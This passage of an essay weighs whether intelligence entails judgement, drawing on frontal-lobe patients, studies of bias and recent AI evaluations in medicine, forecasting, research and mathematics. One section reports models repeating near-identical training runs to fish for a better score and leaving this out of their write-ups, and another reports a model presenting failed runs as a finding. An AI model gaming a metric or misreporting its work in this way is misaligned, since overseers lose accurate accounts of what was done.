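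Shallice and Cipolotti also discuss an architect with an IQ of 125 who had a tumour removed from his right frontal lobe. He kept the basic skills of his profession but could no longer practise it effectively. The researchers who studied him thought he could still develop an idea in more detail but couldn't move from it to a different kind of idea.

### What the IQ scores missed

The obvious objection is that these patients had lost intelligence and the tests didn't detect it. Clinics mostly use the Wechsler scale, which relies heavily on vocabulary and general knowledge that patients mostly acquired before their injury. Psychologists distinguish such "crystallised" intelligence from fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, such as working out which shape completes an unfamiliar pattern. Tests of fluid intelligence also best predict how well someone will do on mental tests in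 general.

In *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, Duncan, Burgess and Emslie (1995) studied patients with frontal lesions whose Wechsler IQs were still superior, and found impairments of 20 to 60 points in their fluid intelligence. Even the smallest impairment was larger than one standard deviation, which is 15 points.

Duncan and other researchers then asked how much of the patients' trouble this loss explained. Roca, Parr and colleagues, in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, tested 44 frontal patients and 33 healthy people of similar age and estimated original IQ. They gave some of the patients and a new healthy group the Hotel Task, a more realistic version of the Six Elements Test. People have 15 minutes to try five jobs, such as making up bills and sorting coins, and are scored on the total number of seconds by which they depart from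 three minutes on each. Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, gave a nine-minute version with three jobs, and a test about decisions in everyday situations, to 32 patients with damage in various parts of the brain and 30 healthy people.

| Study and measure | Patients | Healthy people | Significant after adjusting for fluid IQ? |
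|---|---|---|---|
| Roca and colleagues: fluid IQ | 91 | 104 | – |
| Card-sorting errors | 12.9 | 8.0 | No |
| Words listed in three minutes | 34 | 42 | No |
| Hotel Task, seconds off target | 585 | 319 | Yes |
| Smith and colleagues: fluid IQ | 96 | 107 | – |
| Hotel Task, seconds off target | 335 | 158 | Yes |
| Errors in everyday decisions | 17% | 12% | Yes |

Fluid intelligence therefore seems to explain why frontal patients do badly at sorting cards, but not why they mismanage their time in the Hotel Task. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* reports the same pattern in Parkinson's disease and frontotemporal dementia. Some of the remaining gap could arise because a short test measures fluid intelligence imperfectly, so adjusting for the score may not remove all of its effect. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the same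 adjustment removed the difference in card sorting.

Other results make the fluid-intelligence explanation look even weaker. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory in Frontal Patients* found only a moderate loss of fluid intelligence in its patients, who still listed fewer words than healthy people after adjustment for fluid intelligence.

Researchers also disagree about whether frontal damage is especially harmful to fluid intelligence. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* calls the role of fluid intelligence in frontal patients' difficulties controversial, partly because Tranel and colleagues did not find that frontal damage was linked to lower scores on a pattern-completion test. But they compared 80 frontal patients with 80 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain, and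 both groups may have lost some ability. Woolgar, Parr and colleagues, in *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage within frontal and parietal cortex*, traced the loss to particular regions, only some of them in the frontal lobes. A later study of 227 patients, summarised by Lab Manager, found the loss mostly after damage to the right frontal lobe.

### Biases in healthy people

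People without brain damage can also be good at tests and poor at noticing when to think harder. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Keith Stanovich and Richard West, 2008) compared university students' susceptibility to well-known biases with their scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test. Across seven studies, many of the biases were uncorrelated with the scores. Students with high scores were about as likely as the others to keep spending on something because they had already paid for it, or to be swayed by how a choice was worded.

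In another experiment, the high scorers avoided some other errors more often, such as accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion was believable. Stanovich and West suggest that intelligence helps people who have the relevant knowledge and realise that their first answer needs checking, but does much less to help them realise this. Many of the tests gave each student only one version of a question, so nothing alerted them to the bias.

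University students vary less in ability than the general population, which tends to weaken correlations, but this can't easily explain why the same kind of scores predicted some errors and not others. The students' difficulty also resembles EVR's in one respect, since he too reasoned well once someone had pointed out that there was a problem.

### Why the evidence cuts both ways

Anyone who cites these patients as a warning about AI has to decide whether to call them intelligent. If EVR was intelligent, then intelligence doesn't require the judgement he lacked, which counts against the conceptual claim. If he wasn't, because he had lost fluid intelligence, then judgement seems to be part of intelligence. That supports the conceptual claim, but it also suggests that a machine with enough fluid intelligence would have judgement too.

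EVR may not fit the second description. In the study by Roca and colleagues, people with higher fluid intelligence tended to make fewer card-sorting errors (r = −0.61), and EVR sorted cards very well. This suggests, though only indirectly, that his ability to solve new problems was largely intact.

The results don't show that judgement is a single, separate faculty either. If it were, a patient who had lost it should do badly on every lifelike test. Smith and colleagues found that scores on their three lifelike tests were mostly unrelated, and that the patients with the worst results had damage in quite different places. Roca and colleagues had seen signs of a common problem linked to the right front of the brain, but the later study didn't confirm them. Smith and colleagues suggest that lifelike tasks combine so many mental processes that damage to any of them can spoil the result. On that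 view, "judgement" names many abilities working together, including fluid intelligence.

It is also doubtful that EVR was a powerful optimiser. He could solve the problems that examiners set him, but outside the clinic he lost his savings, his jobs and two marriages. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so by their standard he had become less intelligent, whatever his Wechsler scores. His case shows that someone can score well on tests and still have poor judgement, but not that someone can have broad optimisation power without judgement. It fits the view that nobody can have much of that power without judgement about how to pursue a goal. It shows very little about judgement in choosing goals, because we have no reason to think that his aims were the problem.

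### What a few patients can show

One patient with a high IQ who can't run their own life is enough to refute the claim that anyone with a high IQ can. But one such patient doesn't show that solving test problems and managing daily life depend on separate abilities. Managing several errands may simply be harder than answering test questions, so a mild injury to a single ability could impair the first and spare the second. Researchers usually address this by looking for patients with the opposite pattern, who manage daily life well but do badly on the tests.

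Loring and Meador describe a man known as K.M., whose surgeons removed about a third of the mass of his frontal lobes to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards his IQ was 94, and he became popular in his village, found work easily, served in the army and managed his money without much difficulty. Before the operation his IQ had been only 83, and he had been violent and shown poor judgement. Both his IQ and his judgement improved, so the case does not separate problem-solving from judgement. It is better evidence that diseased tissue can do more harm than missing tissue, and it is a reason not to treat the frontal lobes as the organ of judgement.

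Single cases are also easy to bend to a theory. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the skull of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman. For twenty years most American medical journals that mentioned him relied on a report that he had fully recovered, which suited doctors who denied that different parts of the brain had different functions. Then his own doctor revealed that Gage had become so erratic that his employers wouldn't take him back. Researchers choose single cases because they are striking, so Shallice and Cipolotti recommend combining them with group studies, although those average over very different injuries.

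The age at which the injury happens matters too. EVR had 35 years to learn how people behave before he lost the ability to use what he knew. Loring and Meador contrast him with two people whose frontal lobes were damaged before they were 16 months old. As adults, they stole, attacked people and neglected their children, and unlike EVR they couldn't give the right answers even when asked, presumably because they had never learned them. Two people are too few to settle the matter, but abilities that an adult can lose separately may still depend on each other while a child is learning.

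Brain injuries show which abilities can fail separately in people, but a machine's abilities might divide differently or not at all. The patients are more useful as a guide to testing. EVR would have passed almost any question-and-answer exam, so a better test for the same weakness in a machine would be closer to running a list of errands on a street of shops.

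## Whether AI systems trained by optimisation acquire judgement

EVR could usually solve a problem once an examiner gave it to him, but he often failed to notice problems on his own. AI systems might have the same weakness. Developers have used optimisation to train models that prove famous theorems, but it isn't obvious whether this training also taught them to notice what matters or to choose the right moment to act.

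If broad optimisation power includes judgement within a goal, judgement should improve as models do. A model that gets better at mathematics and programming should usually also get better at choosing which medical test to order. If judgement is a separate ability, the gains should stay mostly with checkable tasks, where people can verify an answer by a method agreed on beforehand, such as writing a proof or a program that has to pass a set of tests. Choosing which problem to study next is much harder to check in this way.

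A task can require judgement even if its answer can be checked. A diagnosis can be checked, for example, but a doctor has no manual for deciding what to ask first. Machines' success at diagnosis is therefore evidence that they can have some judgement, though it doesn't show that they have it where nobody can check the result.

### Diagnosis and forecasting

MAI-DxO, a system that Microsoft described in the journal *Science* in October 2026, chooses its own questions and tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports its results on simulated cases. The system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians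 scored 47 per cent.

A Chinese feature, DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), explains how the system handled the 304 hard cases. One language model plays five doctors:

- One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases and revises it as evidence comes in.
- One orders up to three tests a round, preferring those whose results would tell the likely diseases apart.
- One argues against the leading diagnosis and looks for evidence that doesn't fit it.
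- One suggests cheaper tests that would be just as informative, and can veto expensive ones that would add little.
- One checks the reasoning for contradictions.

In one case, a patient had been falling over for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. The patient had also had gastric bypass surgery and rarely ate fruit. OpenAI's GPT-5, used alone, focused on nerve disorders, ordered several tests and gave an explanation that combined many factors. MAI-DxO picked out the surgery and the diet, identified scurvy as a possible cause and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed the diagnosis. What a patient eats has no obvious bearing on falls until somebody thinks of scurvy, so this is the kind of relevance that Fodor thought computation couldn't handle.

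However, some of the judgement came from people. The researchers found that GPT-5 and an older model, o3, sometimes stuck to their first idea when working alone, and the doctor who argues with the others is meant to prevent this. But according to 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the study's data show that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models. The panel added to their gains but wasn't the main reason for the improvement. We should expect this if judgement comes with optimisation power.

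The comparison with doctors was lopsided because hospitals normally send such hard cases to specialists or a team, and the study included neither. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation measured accuracy and the estimated cost of tests but did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft plans a hospital study.

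Forecasters also have to work out for themselves which facts are relevant to a question, such as whether a government will fall by June. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

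Such a fast change is hard to reconcile with the view that machines can't judge relevance at all. But diagnoses can be checked against the disease the patient had, and forecasts against what happened, such as whether a government fell by the end of June. To distinguish between the two predictions, we need tasks whose answers can't be checked in this way.

### Work without an answer key

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tried to automate its own jobs by giving six models 11 tasks from its daily work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees, so a model would need 100 per cent to take over a task. The best two, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to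 automate Epoch*). The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that needed judgement.

For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Setting a limit too low is a common mistake, but a good researcher would suspect the experiment when a fifth of the runs return nothing. Brian Cantwell Smith similarly argued that someone who sees a coffee cup seem to leap into the air should doubt the observation.

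In November, Epoch published another round of results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). It found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

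On open-ended work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. This suggests that doing well on standard tests and doing well on open-ended work are at least partly separate abilities. But Fable 5.1 had scored 65 per cent a month earlier, so if the two rounds are comparable, performance on open-ended work can also improve very quickly. Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try.

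A correct answer can still leave out something important. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test from a company that sells data to AI developers, describes a client called Anna who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Owners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if they lived in the property for at least two of the five years before the sale. The AI agent correctly answered that both dates would qualify, but it didn't mention that Anna would lose the exclusion around the end of August 2027. If she sold at the end of September 2027, she would have lived there for only about 23 months of the previous five years. A good adviser would have warned her about the deadline without being asked, since sales often fall through.

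Models can also do badly when the result is easy to measure but they have to find the idea themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a new way of training language models. Epoch compared their methods with a recently published human method that neither model had seen. Fable's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gains on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after an adjustment for how much it slowed training.

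Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left its repeats out. This looks like Goodhart's law on a small scale, because the models raised the score without improving the method.

Poor judgement about ideas can't explain all of this, because the models also had difficulty carrying ideas out. Newer models, probably trained on the human paper, still failed to match it, and so did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper's text. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast, and say that models now score far better than they would have a year ago.

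Failing to question a set-up can also matter outside research. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) found that Claude models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

### Mathematics and the choice of problems

The gap between what AI can do and what people agree this shows is widest in mathematics. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was perhaps the most famous open problem in the subject. A search through random strings of symbols would never have found such a proof. The AI must have been very good at telling promising ideas from hopeless ones, which is a form of judgement about how to reach a given goal.

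People had chosen the goal, though. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. David Hilbert put it on a list of important problems in 1900, and a century later the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof. By then, mathematicians had shown that many other results would follow from it. An AI company that picked the problem relied on well over a century of other people's judgement about what was worth proving.

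Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to this use of famous problems two months before the proof. Tao (2026) published their declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It came a week after AI had solved another of the biggest open problems (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*). The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. A solution used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying until students could learn them. Companies that rush to announce solutions cut this process short.

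The declaration is mostly about what happens to human understanding, and it doesn't settle whether machines have judgement. It does show why a proof is weaker evidence of judgement than it used to be. A person could hardly have proved the Riemann hypothesis without understanding a great deal of mathematics and having good taste in problems, because people develop both as they learn to prove theorems, but a machine may learn to prove theorems without developing either.

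Not everyone accepts the medallists' distinction. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that standards of understanding have always changed and that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding but points out that universities have rewarded output for decades by counting papers and citations. Doğan also questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proofs and go no further.

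Doğan's complaint about universities is fair, and it weakens the contrast between people and machines, because many human mathematicians also work on whatever problem will get them published. But somebody must have chosen well for the famous problems to be worth solving, and it's an open question whether a model could choose problems that well.

### Can models choose good questions?

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested this in political science. They asked 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each proposal needed an important question and a design that could answer it. The models first read summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist who had supervised Hall's doctorate. Each model made 15 attempts, and more than 260 of the proposals were usable.

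PhD students and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing who had written which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly, and which proposal would teach us more about something important if nobody knew the answers yet.

Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9 per cent of the time. Early models tended to suggest comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although the two groups may differ in many other ways. From January 2026, nearly all the new models beat Snyder on design. They had learned to look for natural experiments, in which some event divides people into groups more or less by chance. But graders still found most of the models' questions much less valuable than Snyder's.

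The models learned the part of research that has clear standards and lagged behind on the part that depends on taste. This seems to fit the view that judgement is separate from optimisation power, but the human graders did not consistently agree about the quality of the questions. Hall and Myers therefore wonder whether question quality is a meaningful target, or whether people value a question partly because another person asked it.

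The graders can favour Snyder overall and still disagree about individual pairs. Suppose two graders each independently prefer Snyder's question 70 per cent of the time. They will both choose Snyder's question in 49 per cent of pairs and the model's in 9 per cent, so they will agree on 58 per cent by chance alone. A result like that would mean the graders were responding to something in Snyder's papers but had no shared view about which of the models' questions came closest to it.

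The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage. Snyder's papers were highly cited, so they represent the best of a long career, while each model's score covers all its usable attempts. A fairer test might let a model write a thousand questions and submit the one it rates highest. This would also test how well the model judges its own ideas, which the models in Epoch's tests did badly.

Results in other fields may differ. Hall and Myers mention an estimate by a group called P-Zero that AI's taste in experiments already exceeds a human expert baseline in AI research, where results are cleaner than in politics. The estimate fits poorly with the failures Owen and Bye describe, though recognising a promising experiment is probably easier than inventing a successful method.

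### Explaining the gap

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Both can be true, and a growing gap doesn't show that judgement has stopped improving. If a model's score on verifiable tasks rose from 50 to 95 while its score on open-ended tasks rose from 30 to 60, the gap would grow from 20 points to 35 even though the open-ended score had doubled.

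The gap may exist because models lack some capacity that judgement needs, such as the ability to assess whether a task makes sense. GPT-6 Astra's empty runs fit this explanation. The scurvy case counts against it, because the system that found the answer used the same kind of language model as the one that missed it. If a standing instruction to look for contrary evidence is enough to bring out an ability, the model must already have had most of it. Like EVR, the model may need something to prompt it to use that ability.

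However, prompting can't help a model that fails to recognise better work, because the model could criticise its first draft repeatedly and still keep it. The models' preference for their own output over better human work is therefore the best evidence in Epoch's results for a real lack of judgement.

Training may explain the gap better. Developers can give a model millions of mathematics problems and reward it for every correct answer. They can't easily do this for research questions, because people have to compare the questions and don't agree. Suppose a grader picks the better of two questions with probability p, and each is equally likely to be the better one. The grader's choice then carries

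1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information about which is better. If p is 0.9, that is about 0.53 bits. If p is 0.6, it is about 0.03, so a developer would need roughly eighteen times as many comparisons to learn as much. If p is 0.5, the grader might as well toss a coin, and no number of comparisons will help.

This explanation accounts for several of the results. Graders can say what makes a design convincing, and models overtook Snyder on design before they did on questions. We would also expect models rewarded for measured results to repeat training runs in search of a lucky score. The explanation also covers why forecasting improved so much, since thousands of past questions have known outcomes. If this explanation is right, optimisation can produce judgement wherever developers find a reliable way to score it, and they have begun to score whether models ask users questions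 at the right time.

Defenders of optimisation still face a difficulty, because someone has to decide what counts as a good question before anybody can reward it. If developers used citations as the score, a model might learn to ask fashionable questions. A model trained on Snyder's choices might ask good questions like Snyder's but overlook a subject that Snyder never considered.

The gap may also be partly an illusion that comes from judging machines by human standards. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that AI is likely to combine superhuman performance in some areas with errors that few people would make. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but deny that it can yield a single score, because there are so many possible goals and environments that any weighting of them is arbitrary.

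On this view, the things humans happen to be good at are an unfair standard. We can't communicate by echolocation or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and we would look stupid if a dolphin tested us in the sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that surprising mistakes don't, on their own, show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. They add that excelling at one kind of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't show that a system has broad abilities either.

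This is a good reply to someone who cites a single silly error, but it is weaker against a pattern of errors, and models repeatedly accepted their first attempts in several kinds of research work. It is also more useful to opponents of the conceptual claim than to people who have to use the system. Anna needed to know about the deadline, even if the agent was intelligent in a strange way. Unfair comparisons can also favour AI systems. MAI-DxO was compared on hard medical cases with generalists, who would normally have referred those cases on.

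Better tests might show how much of the gap remains once the comparison is fair. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition, and suggests borrowing some from psychologists who study babies and animals. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces her proposal with the cautionary example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was reacting to small movements his questioners didn't know they were making.

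A written test can give a model similar help. Asking whether a patient's diet matters, for example, already draws attention to the diet. Anna's question gave no such hint about August 2027, so it is a better test of judgement, even though it is much easier than the Riemann hypothesis.

Whether an outcome can be checked depends partly on time and money, so the boundary between what can and can't be checked can move. The owners of a dam can check in the morning how much its controller earned overnight. They may need four years to learn whether it harmed the fish, and they might never know whether it was right to ignore a faint noise in the turbine hall. A controller trained on old records of prices, storms and failed turbines might become very good at judging all three, but its judgement about the fish would depend on whether anyone had counted them.
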